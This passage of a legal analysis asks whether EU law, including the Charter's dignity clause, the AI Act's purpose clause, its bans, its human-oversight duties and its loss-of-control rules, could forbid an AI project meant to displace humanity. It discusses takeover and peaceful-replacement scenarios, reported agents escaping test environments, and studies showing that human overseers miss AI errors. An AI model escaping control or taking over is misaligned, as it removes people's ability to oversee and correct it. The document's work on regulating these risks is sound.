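| Measure | What developers could still do | Main weakness compared with a ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | Train systems that an authority has approved | The authority may misjudge a system |
| Temporary moratorium | Resume training after a set date | It may expire before anyone knows how to control the systems |
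| Duty to show safety first | Train once they have good evidence that it is safe | Some dangers may appear only in the full-sized system |

Under the approach in *Sky Österreich*, a milder measure defeats a ban only if it would work as well. Licensing would work as well if inspectors could reliably tell safe systems from dangerous ones. If they cannot, one mistaken licence could be fatal, and the reasoning in *Swedish Match* favours the ban. A moratorium only delays developers' work, and parliament can extend it while the danger lasts. A permanent ban would have to work better than a renewable moratorium. It is hard to see why it would, except that a future parliament might give in to pressure and let the moratorium lapse.

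The most serious alternative to a ban is a duty to show safety first. EU law already applies a similar rule to medicines, which companies may not sell until they have shown that the benefits outweigh the risks. Kirchhof wants a comparable legal test of whether a machine that increasingly runs itself has a recognisable and legitimate aim, and whether its means are suitable, necessary and reasonable. Developers would then have to justify their machines, whereas in an ordinary constitutional case the state has to justify its restrictions. As long as nobody can show that a system with the forbidden abilities is safe, this duty stops the same training runs as a ban. If somebody finds a way to show it, the reason for the ban disappears. A legislature that wants its law to survive in court should therefore probably choose this duty, and require developers to produce the evidence from smaller systems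 before they train a large one.

A safety test would not stop peaceful replacement, because a system that harmed nobody would pass. But parliament can still use a milder measure than a ban on training AI systems, by requiring that human beings hold public offices and make certain decisions. That would prevent machines from taking over government while restricting research less than a ban would. Neither measure would prevent people from choosing to have no children.

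The last step is to weigh the ban's benefits against its harms. The company could point to lost medicines and scientific discoveries, which matter to patients as well as investors. The EU would point to the number of lives at risk and the fact that extinction is irreversible. Extinction seems to outweigh those losses, so a court should first require a coherent account of the danger, as the German judges did in the collider case. Given such an account, an EU court would probably leave most of the weighing to the legislature. It would look more favourably on a ban with clear limits, such as a review every two years and an exception for safety research. In *Sky Österreich*, the judges similarly noted that the news extracts had to be short and used only in news programmes.

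### If dignity cannot be weighed

If the project violates human dignity, the court cannot weigh these freedoms against that violation, because dignity is inviolable. The company would therefore put all its effort into denying any violation, and the court would have to settle the case by defining dignity.

This helps the resident less than one might expect, because under *Omega* a court can still strike down a ban that covers more than dignity requires.

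Some lawyers would let dignity override all competing rights and interests, but only in very rare cases. Hufen's defence of absolute protection depends on courts confining it to grave cases, and the ban on torture works this way. No emergency justifies torture, and judges can maintain this because they do not call every hardship torture. Kirchhof also allows for a few inviolable limits, which researchers must respect even when they work with partners under foreign law. On this view, dignity would rule out a plan to exterminate people or to treat them as raw material. Judges would decide less clear cases under the right to life and the proportionality test.

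Sceptics reply that letting dignity override all other interests does not help when the risk is uncertain. A project may have a one per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, or a chance that nobody can estimate. Forbidding every risk of a dignity violation would rule out much of ordinary life, since almost any powerful institution might one day degrade somebody, but waiting until a violation is certain would be too late. Judges would therefore have to decide how much risk is too much, and to do that they would have to weigh the interests they were supposed to exclude. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy has argued that German judges already do this, because they consider competing interests when they decide whether a treatment violates dignity at all.

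The sceptics are right about developers who take risks without wanting a catastrophe. Judging those developers requires considering how likely the harm is and how burdensome it would be to prevent, and an absolute rule cannot take account of either. The sceptics' objection is weaker when a company intends to subjugate or kill people, because a court can judge a plan without knowing whether it will succeed. In the hijacked airliner case, the German judges condemned what the state proposed to do to the passengers before anyone had shot down a plane. Peaceful replacement is again the exception, since its planners need not intend to degrade anyone.

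A parliament drafting a ban would do well to base it mainly on life, public safety and democratic control, and to mention dignity only as a further reason. If it relied on dignity alone, its lawyers would have to prove that training a machine in itself violates dignity, and the strongest part of their case, the evidence of the machine's dangers, might count for very little.

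## The EU AI Act's human-centric purpose clause and recitals

EU legislators passed a general law on AI in 2024, with "human-centric" AI as one of its aims. They have never banned AI meant to displace humanity, but if the human-centric aim has legal force of its own, the resident could rely on this existing law.

Article 1(1) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a purpose clause, an operative article that sets out what a law is for. The Act's purposes are to improve the EU's internal market, to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy" AI, to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and Charter rights against AI's harmful effects, and to support innovation.

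The legislature gave its reasons in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble. Recital 1 largely repeats Article 1(1). Under recital 6, AI should be human-centric "as a prerequisite" and should be "a tool for people", with the "ultimate aim" of making human lives better. Recital 8 links the "European human-centric approach" to the legislature's hope that the EU will lead the world in secure and ethical AI. Recital 27 summarises earlier ethics guidelines, and recital 28 explains the Act's bans partly by reference to human dignity.

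Recital 6 is the most useful passage for the resident because it says AI should "serve as a tool for people". A tool's user decides what to do with it, so a machine meant to take over from its users is hardly a tool. The recital's wording is closer to the authorship version of the collective reading than anything in the Charter.

### What "human-centric" meant in 2019

The term "human-centric" came into the Act from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission appointed in 2018. In the glossary of its April 2019 ethics guidelines, the group described a human-centric approach as one that keeps human values central to the development and use of AI by ensuring respect for fundamental rights. It based those rights on dignity and the special moral status of the human being. It also mentioned the flourishing of future generations, but in a remark about sustainability that covered the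 natural environment as well.

Recital 27 defines human agency and oversight, one of the group's seven principles, to mean that people develop and use AI as "a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy", and that humans can appropriately control and oversee it. The principle therefore covers how people treat one another through AI and whether they can control particular systems, but not whether humanity must always remain in charge.

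Some members had wanted firmer limits. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that he had worked on a list of non-negotiable "red lines". The list included, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. The group dropped the term and published a list of "critical concerns" instead. This is one participant's account, but it suggests the experts considered ruling out uncontrollable AI and decided not to.

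### What recitals and purpose clauses can do

Unlike an operative article, a recital cannot impose duties. In *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998), the Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the operative provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a recital cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to an article's wording. The Court repeated this rule in *Puppinck*, the appeal by the "One of Us" organisers, but also accepted that recitals can clarify what the legislature intended.

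Within those limits, a recital can change the outcome of a case. An EU regulation gives airline passengers fixed compensation when an airline cancels their flight, but its articles on delays mention only help such as meals and hotels. In *Sturgeon* (2009), which involved a family who reached Frankfurt about 25 hours late, the Court noted that a recital mentions long delays when describing the circumstances in which airlines need not pay compensation. That would make little sense if airlines never owed compensation for delays. The Court also relied on equal treatment and the aim of protecting passengers, and held that passengers who arrive at least three hours late can claim compensation.

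A law's stated purpose can have a similar effect. In *Google Spain* (2014), Google ran its search engine from the United States, and its Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. The EU's data protection directive covered processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in a member state. Because the directive aimed to protect people's privacy effectively and completely, the Court interpreted that phrase broadly and applied EU law to the American company.

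The same was true of *Brüstle*, where the Court read "human embryo" widely. In all of these cases, an operative article already created a right or a duty, and the Court decided its scope.

### Could "a tool for people" make the project unlawful?

The resident has no such article to extend. Article 1(1) is operative, but it places no duty on a company and sets no penalty. It also only promotes human-centric AI, which does not outlaw other kinds, just as a law to promote electric cars does not ban petrol ones. The company could also point to the same sentence's references to innovation and the internal market.

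A judge who treated recital 6 as a ban would have to derive the whole prohibition from the recital. Even in *Sturgeon*, which is controversial because many lawyers think the Court rewrote the regulation, the judges extended a right to compensation that the articles had already created. The Act's fines would make such a ruling even harder to justify. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and courts are reluctant to let authorities impose penalties that large for conduct that no article clearly forbids.

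If a court did accept "a tool for people" as a standard, a system that killed everyone would obviously fail it. So would a system that people could never again overrule, particularly if the court read recital 6 together with recital 27's words about control.

It is less clear whether recital 6 rules out peaceful replacement. For most of the process, the machines would be excellent tools, and the people they served might be healthier and happier than anyone before them. The recital's "ultimate aim" is human well-being, and a shrinking population that lives well satisfies it. The resident could reply that a tool does not inherit its owner's house. That is a fair reading of "tool", but a system that people could still switch off would remain a tool even if they never did. The recital also does not oblige people to have descendants who will use the system.

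The recitals would help more if the company used manipulation or deception. Article 5 of the Act bans AI that manipulates people into behaviour likely to cause significant harm. Under Recital 29, the harm may build up over time and affect groups, and the company need not intend it. If the system gradually deceived people into giving up control of their affairs, a judge could cite the recitals on human autonomy to read this ban broadly. The claim would then depend on deception and harm, and a handover that people freely choose involves neither.

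### The bans in Article 5

Article 5 originally prohibited eight practices, and the legislature has since added two. Most of these ten practices wrong someone who can at least be described.

| Banned practice, in outline | Person wronged |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful manipulation through hidden or deceptive techniques | The person manipulated, or others harmed |
| Harmful exploitation of age, disability or hardship | The vulnerable person |
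| Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment | The person with the bad score |
| Predicting crimes solely from someone's profile or personality | The supposed future offender |
| Untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases | The people in the images |
| Reading emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | The employee or student |
| Using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation | The person categorised |
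| Live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Everyone who passes the cameras |
| Making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent | The person depicted |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Children, even if the image shows no real child |

The legislature explained in recital 28 that manipulative, exploitative and controlling practices contradict respect for human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. It used dignity as a reason for banning these practices, not as a separate ban for judges to apply. Recital 31 links dignity more specifically to social scoring, which may violate "the right to dignity and non-discrimination" of the people it excludes.

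Article 5 of the AI Act contains a closed list of prohibited practices. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter, describes the article as marking the "legal frontiers" of AI in the EU and points out that the legislators assessed these risks themselves rather than leaving the assessment to someone else in a later case. In the Biotechnology Directive, by contrast, the examples only illustrate a general clause on "ordre public" and morality. The AI Act has no such clause under which the resident could argue that replacing humanity is worse than the listed examples and therefore also prohibited.

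Article 5 also does not ban AI systems for being too intelligent, being able to copy themselves or being impossible to switch off. Its list of prohibited practices does not mention extinction, loss of control or replacement. The Act's human oversight duties (Article 14) and its rules for general-purpose models do address loss of control, but they regulate AI systems and models instead of banning them.

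Even the existing bans have had little practical effect so far. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement action a year after the bans took effect in February 2025.

### Training before release

A company that is only training its system has a further defence. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The legislature explained in recital 25 that it wanted to respect freedom of science (Article 13 of the Charter) and not undermine research.

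The company could not easily rely on Article 2(6), because taking over from humanity is not solely a scientific purpose. It could rely on Article 2(8) until release. But keeping the system in-house would not exempt it forever, since "putting into service" includes a company's own first use of a system in the EU for its intended purpose. That timing makes sense for an ordinary product, but if a system's intended purpose is to take over, the Act would begin to apply just as the takeover began. A system might also escape during training, before anyone had put it to use. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government's takeover project might never come under it.

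Article 2(8) still requires developers to follow other applicable EU law, and recital 25 says they should observe recognised ethical standards. The resident might argue that "applicable Union law" includes the Charter and its dignity clause. That argument is circular, because the Charter applies to a dispute only if some other rule of EU law covers it, and Article 2(8) excludes the training from the Act. The claim against the company under Article 1 of the Charter therefore probably fails here.

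The same exclusion makes a national ban easier to defend. The company would cite recital 1 and its bar on national restrictions on developing AI. Germany could reply, citing *Nilsson*, that if the operative articles do not apply to development before release, a recital cannot extend them to it. Recital 9 also leaves room for some national laws that fall outside the Act's scope or pursue other public interests. The Court of Justice has not settled the question, and the company could still argue that the legislature left research unregulated so that it would be free everywhere in the EU. But Germany has the better textual argument, at least for a ban limited to training. A German ban on selling or using the finished system would conflict with the Act more directly.

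### The 2026 amendment

The EU legislature has already added two prohibitions on AI through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which it adopted on 8 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July and that the prohibitions have applied since 2 December. They cover AI that makes or alters realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

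Most of the amendment eases the burden on companies. It delays the rules for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028. The legislature blamed late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

Dignity appears in the reasons for both new bans. In the recitals, the legislature described the harm that fake intimate images do to "victims' human dignity" and listed Article 1 of the Charter among the rights that the bans protect. Although it invoked dignity, it also explained why the bans' interference with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business is proportionate, citing their narrow wording. Making an image is not a banned practice if the depicted adult freely and explicitly consents.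 Consent made no difference in the French rulings on dwarf-throwing, so the EU's approach would be more favorable to a company that planned to replace only people who agreed.

The ban on child abuse material supports the collective reading better, since it also covers wholly synthetic images that show no real child. The legislature worried that such material makes sexual violence against children seem normal. As in *Omega*, it could forbid the images because of the attitude they spread, without identifying a victim. But it still wanted to protect actual children, and ending humanity by agreement endangers nobody in that way.

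Under recital 12 of the amendment, the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. But companies may not release a system intended to make the forbidden material. They also may not release one that foreseeably and repeatably makes it, unless they have taken reasonable and adequate precautions, which might include filtering prompts and training the model to refuse.

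Legislators could copy this structure and forbid the release of systems that are intended to displace humanity, or that could foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards. The first part would apply to the company in the example if it was honest about its plans. The second part would need different wording, because a developer can repeatedly test whether a model produces a fake photograph but not whether it causes extinction. A ban on release would still leave the training lawful, so legislators would also have to amend Article 2(8).

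The EU probably has the power to pass such a law. It adopted both the AI Act and the amendment under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures that improve the internal market. If member states began to adopt different bans on training, a single EU rule would remove the differences. The Court upheld the EU ban on snus on a similar basis.

The amendment also shows roughly how long a new ban takes. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its vote on 16 June 2026, after an agreement with the Council, which represents the governments. The bans applied from December 2026, slightly more than a year after the proposal. That is quick for the EU, but a company could train a powerful system in the same time.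 Agreement was also unusually easy, since few politicians want to defend software that makes fake nude images of people.

### Von der Leyen's call to "pace the frontier"

On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe should "pace the frontier". *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she warned about AI systems that improve themselves and referred to recent cases of agents escaping their test environments. She argued that if the people who build AI say it is time to slow down, politicians should be equally clear.

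Her proposal was modest. According to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026), she promised to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support the industry's own efforts. She also wanted to work with countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom on testing and early warning, and called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place". In the same speech she announced legislation for children that would ban access to social media under the age of 13. So she was willing to propose an outright ban, but did not propose one for advanced AI.

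Critics objected to the speech for different reasons. Soares and Jahangir quote Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, who thought Brussels still lacked "clear red lines" and had not said what Europe would do about a system that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had joined the technology industry in weakening digital rules. Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions, and Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that most leading developers are outside Europe.

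EU leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they heard from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has warned about its dangers. The leaders also worried that Europe was falling behind, since a plan to build very large computing centres had stalled. A Chinese news report, *不甘在AI竞赛中掉队！欧盟首次举行领导人AI专题峰会* (牛, 2026), adds that Mistral wanted Europe to speed up, while Estonia and Finland asked for an EU mechanism to deal with serious AI safety incidents. Such a mechanism could matter a great deal in an emergency, but it would not forbid anyone to build a system. No Commission proposal to ban AI that might displace humanity is known to have followed.

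### Adding a ban through the yearly review

According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the official text of the review clause, the Commission must assess once a year whether the list of banned practices needs amending and report to Parliament and the Council, which gives it a regular chance to propose changes. The Commission can add new uses to the list of high-risk systems itself, within limits, but only Parliament and the Council can change the list of banned practices in Article 5.

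The European Commission published its first assessment, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026. It set two conditions for reconsidering the list. A new practice must undermine EU values or Charter rights, and other EU legislation must not fully cover it. The displacement of humanity could meet both conditions more easily than it could support a lawsuit, because the Commission could rely on democracy or dignity as a value even if displacement violated nobody's rights, and no other EU law forbids it.

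The evidence would be a bigger problem. The Commission reviewed 3,791 incidents from the OECD's database, covering January 2024 to May 2025. It excluded merely hypothetical incidents and concentrated on damage that had happened or was reasonably likely to happen. That is a sensible way to find harms such as fake nude images, but a catastrophe that can happen only once will not show up in such a database in time, although near misses might. There is a precedent for acting earlier, since the drafters of the Charter banned reproductive cloning without waiting for cases.

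There was also little demand for more bans. Most of the member states present at the consultation in May 2025 saw no need to change the list of bans, which had applied for only three months, and just over a tenth of the 547 respondents to a public consultation suggested additions. One state proposed banning AI intended to create malware. The Commission thought existing law covered the danger but promised to keep monitoring it. The only gap the Commission identified in its conclusion concerned sexual images, and Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the amendment that closed it.

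The next assessment, due in 2026, could take account of the July incident in which AI agents escaped and of the warnings von der Leyen repeated in September. The resident can send the Commission evidence, as anyone can, but cannot make it propose a ban. Article 112 requires a proposal only "if necessary", and after *Puppinck* a court is unlikely to decide for the Commission whether one is necessary.

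## The EU AI Act's human oversight duties and its rules on loss of control

The AI Act requires a way for people to step in for some systems. It also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. It does not ban systems that nobody can switch off, but the resident could argue that its rules rest on a wider principle that humans must stay in charge, and ask a court to apply that principle to the company.

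### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The oversight duty in Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Some are products, or safety parts of products, that EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices. The others serve purposes listed in an annex, including hiring, grading exams, credit scoring, policing and helping judges. The duty does not apply to any of them before December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that listed systems already on the market by then stay exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

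Paragraph 1 of the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build them into the system "when technically feasible", specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

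Under paragraph 4, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

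Understanding the system may be the hardest of these requirements to meet. Laulhé Shaelou and Razmetaeva (2024), in *Challenges to Fundamental Human Rights in the age of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, quote a remark that many modern systems are so complicated that no person or group fully understands them. The stop button is a more definite requirement. A company that sold a hiring system designed to resist shutdown would break Article 14. It could hardly call a stop button disproportionate, because paragraph 3 makes the safeguards depend on the system's autonomy. For the listed uses, the Act will therefore keep systems that can't be stopped off the market, which no dignity clause has done.

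Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires a human decision before action, while the rest requires only that people be able to step in. The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

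Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the developer's instructions, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The authority requirement is the important one for the resident, because an employee who would be dismissed for pressing the stop button does not meet the standard.

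### Control of a system and control of a society

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include taking over from humanity. The company could not avoid the list just by describing its product vaguely, because a system's "intended purpose" includes what the developer says in promotional material and statements, as the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show. If the company offered its system for hiring or credit scoring, Article 14 would apply to those uses. But if a cabinet let the same system decide foreign policy, that use would not be on the list.

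Article 14 also applies to each AI system separately, which is a more serious limitation. A country could have separate AI systems running its hospitals, banks, power grid and tax office, each with a stop button and a trained overseer. If after 30 years nobody remembered how to do the work without them, pressing any of the buttons would cause a disaster. Every deployer would still comply with the Act, but people would have lost control in any sense that matters under the authorship version of the collective reading.

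Article 14's stated aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights fits the individual reading better, because these belong to particular people. Legal scholars also tend to treat oversight as a tool for protecting them. For example, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) examine it in *Better together?* as a means of achieving fairness. Humanity could be replaced peacefully without endangering anyone's health or treating anyone unfairly.

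The Act's recital 61, on courts, comes closer to a rule about who governs. AI may support judges but should not replace them, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A judge could use that sentence to interpret the duties for AI in courts. But a recital is not binding on its own, and the Act has no equivalent for ministers or members of parliament.

### The older right to a human decision

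EU law limited automated decisions long before the AI Act, through the 1995 Data Protection Directive and later Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A typical example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

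A fully automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

The Court of Justice read Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for lenders. After being refused a loan, an applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a company could avoid Article 22 by adding a final human reviewer who nearly always follows the machine. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle,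 which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

This helps the resident in one respect, because the Court disregarded human involvement that was only formal. A handover in which ministers signed whatever a machine proposed would raise the same problem. But Article 22 concerns decisions about a particular person, so it would probably not apply to a machine that made general rules, such as income tax rates or the criminal code. Explicit consent can also make an automated decision lawful, so Article 22 is a poor model for a rule against a handover that everyone agrees to.

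### Do human overseers catch mistakes?

Article 14 protects people only if overseers notice when something is wrong, and experiments suggest that they often do not. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

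The Commission's Joint Research Centre studied two of the Act's high-risk uses, hiring and lending. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues gave AI recommendations to 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The participants followed a discriminatory system's advice as readily as a fair system's, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that professionals needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. Even a fully reliable stop button would not change those priorities or provide that guidance.

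*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a broader review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, suggests that the difficulty will grow. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The AI would usually be better at the task if the system being overseen outperformed humans at nearly everything.

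*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that there is no evidence that human oversight works. That claim is too broad, because these experiments tested whether people spot a wrong answer among many plausible ones. Stopping a system that has plainly gone wrong is a different task and may be much easier, at least if the system does not resist or hide what it is doing.

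Still, the evidence weakens the resident's argument from Article 14. A judge who found a principle of human control in the Act would be generalising from a duty that may give people only nominal control. The same evidence would help a parliament defend a ban, because the company could not easily argue that oversight is a milder measure that works equally well.

### Loss of control in the rules for general-purpose models

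The Act's rules on general-purpose models are more relevant to the displacement of humanity. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. Articles 51 to 55 impose extra duties for models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models because of their capabilities. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends.

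The definition of systemic risk is unusually useful to the resident because it covers foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". It is in an operative article and, unlike Article 14, covers harm to something larger than individuals. A lawyer could argue that a society that permanently loses control of its own affairs has suffered such an effect, even if each member is comfortable.

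Under Article 55, developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Most developers can add safeguards and carry on, but a company that intends its product to take over could mitigate the risk of a takeover only by giving up that plan.

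The examples of systemic risk in recital 110 include models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model may pursue something other than what people wanted. The company could argue that its takeover falls outside this wording because it is intended. A court should give that argument little weight, since the list is not exhaustive and a deliberate catastrophe is no safer than an accidental one. But the recital does show the scale of harm the legislature had in mind. It describes a chain reaction that might affect up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", and does not mention humanity as a whole.

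The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed among the possible causes.

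A takeover that killed people or left them unable to overrule the system would normally begin with a loss of control in this sense. Peaceful replacement might not, because if people could still shut the system down but preferred not to, no one would have lost the ability that the Code protects. The definition also refers to "a model", so, like Article 14, it is hard to apply to a society that depends on many systems, each of which somebody could stop.

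Signatories also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is the closest thing in the EU's AI rules to a duty to stop training. But each signatory writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, subject to the Commission's supervision, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

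### Whether the duties reach training and internal use

The Act's text is unclear on whether its duties on systemic risk apply before a model is released. Article 55 refers to systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model, and recital 110 says that such risks can arise along its entire lifecycle. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat that lifecycle as beginning with the large initial training run. But the Act excludes development before release, and its duties fall on a "provider", defined as someone who places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service.

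One can reconcile these passages by looking at what the company does later. If it intends to sell the model, it must assess the dangers that arose during training before the release date, because by then it must be able to show that it has done so. If it never releases the model or puts it to use, it is hard to call the company a provider.

Internal use falls between these cases. "Placing on the market" means supplying others, so on the articles alone, a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on the market. But putting a *system* into service includes the company's own use of it, and recital 97 treats a model built into such a system as being on the market. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant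 duties. The resident therefore has a reasonable argument that the Act covers a company that lets an unreleased model run its laboratory. However, the argument rests largely on a recital, and the company would answer that a laboratory improving its own model is still doing development.

### The Commission's powers under Article 93

Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

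*Article 93* lets the European Commission make three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate". It may request that a provider take measures to comply with certain duties. It may request mitigation if it has evaluated the model and has a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before any request, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue in which the provider may offer commitments.

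Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. An independent scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission may then evaluate the model, including by examining its source code. According to Orrick, the 2026 amendment clarified the AI Office's powers of inspection and made it the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company builds both. If the company in the example built both the model and the system, the AI Office could therefore examine both.

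Article 93 does not give the Commission a clear power to stop a training run. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability to others. For AI systems, a recall aims to return a system to its developer, take it out of service or disable its use, according to the definitions reproduced by Osborne Clarke. Returning a model to its developer would not protect people if the developer wanted the model to take over. The power to request mitigation is more promising, because its wording does not limit it to sales. After evaluating a model already on the market, the Commission might ask the company to suspend work on a more powerful version until it had better safeguards. The company would probably challenge such a request in court, and no reported judgment decides whether Article 93 allows it.

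The resident cannot force any of this to happen. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but only companies that build on a general-purpose model have the right to complain about that model to the AI Office.

### Could a court generalise from these rules?

A supporter of a general principle of human control would emphasise how often the idea recurs in EU law. Under data protection law, people can insist on a human decision. Overseers of high-risk systems must be able to stop them, human judges must have the last word, and developers of the strongest models must deal with the risk of losing control of them. EU judges have inferred unwritten principles, such as the ban on age discrimination, from scattered rules before. *SCHUFA* shows that they will also protect rules on human decision-making from evasion.

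However, the Court refused to generalise in a similar case, *Audiolux* (2009). Minority shareholders of the broadcaster RTL complained that a large shareholder had sold its stake to Bertelsmann on terms not offered to them. They argued that several EU company law provisions protecting minority shareholders reflected a general principle of equal treatment. The Court held that the existence of such provisions does not by itself establish a general principle, particularly when each has a well-defined scope. It added that general principles have constitutional status, whereas the detailed rule the shareholders wanted required choices that a legislature should make.

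The rules on human control are narrow in a similar way. Each has its own list of uses, thresholds and exceptions. To derive a ban on the company's project from them, a court would have to make the same kind of legislative choices.

A further objection is that the Act is largely product safety law, which assumes that somebody will make the product. The legislature acknowledged in recital 110 that the strongest models might escape human control, and it responded by requiring tests, reports and mitigation. Those duties begin at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and nothing in the Act forbids a company to exceed it. The lack of a ban is therefore hard to read as an accidental omission that judges should correct.

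I think the product-safety reading describes the current Act better. The idea of human control can still influence how strictly judges and regulators interpret the existing duties. They could hold, for instance, that people do not "effectively" oversee a system if they approve everything it proposes, or that a developer has not mitigated the risk of losing control if its only safeguard is another AI system that nobody understands. Under those interpretations, a company would have great difficulty complying if it wanted to sell a takeover system in the EU, though it might have none if it only trained one.

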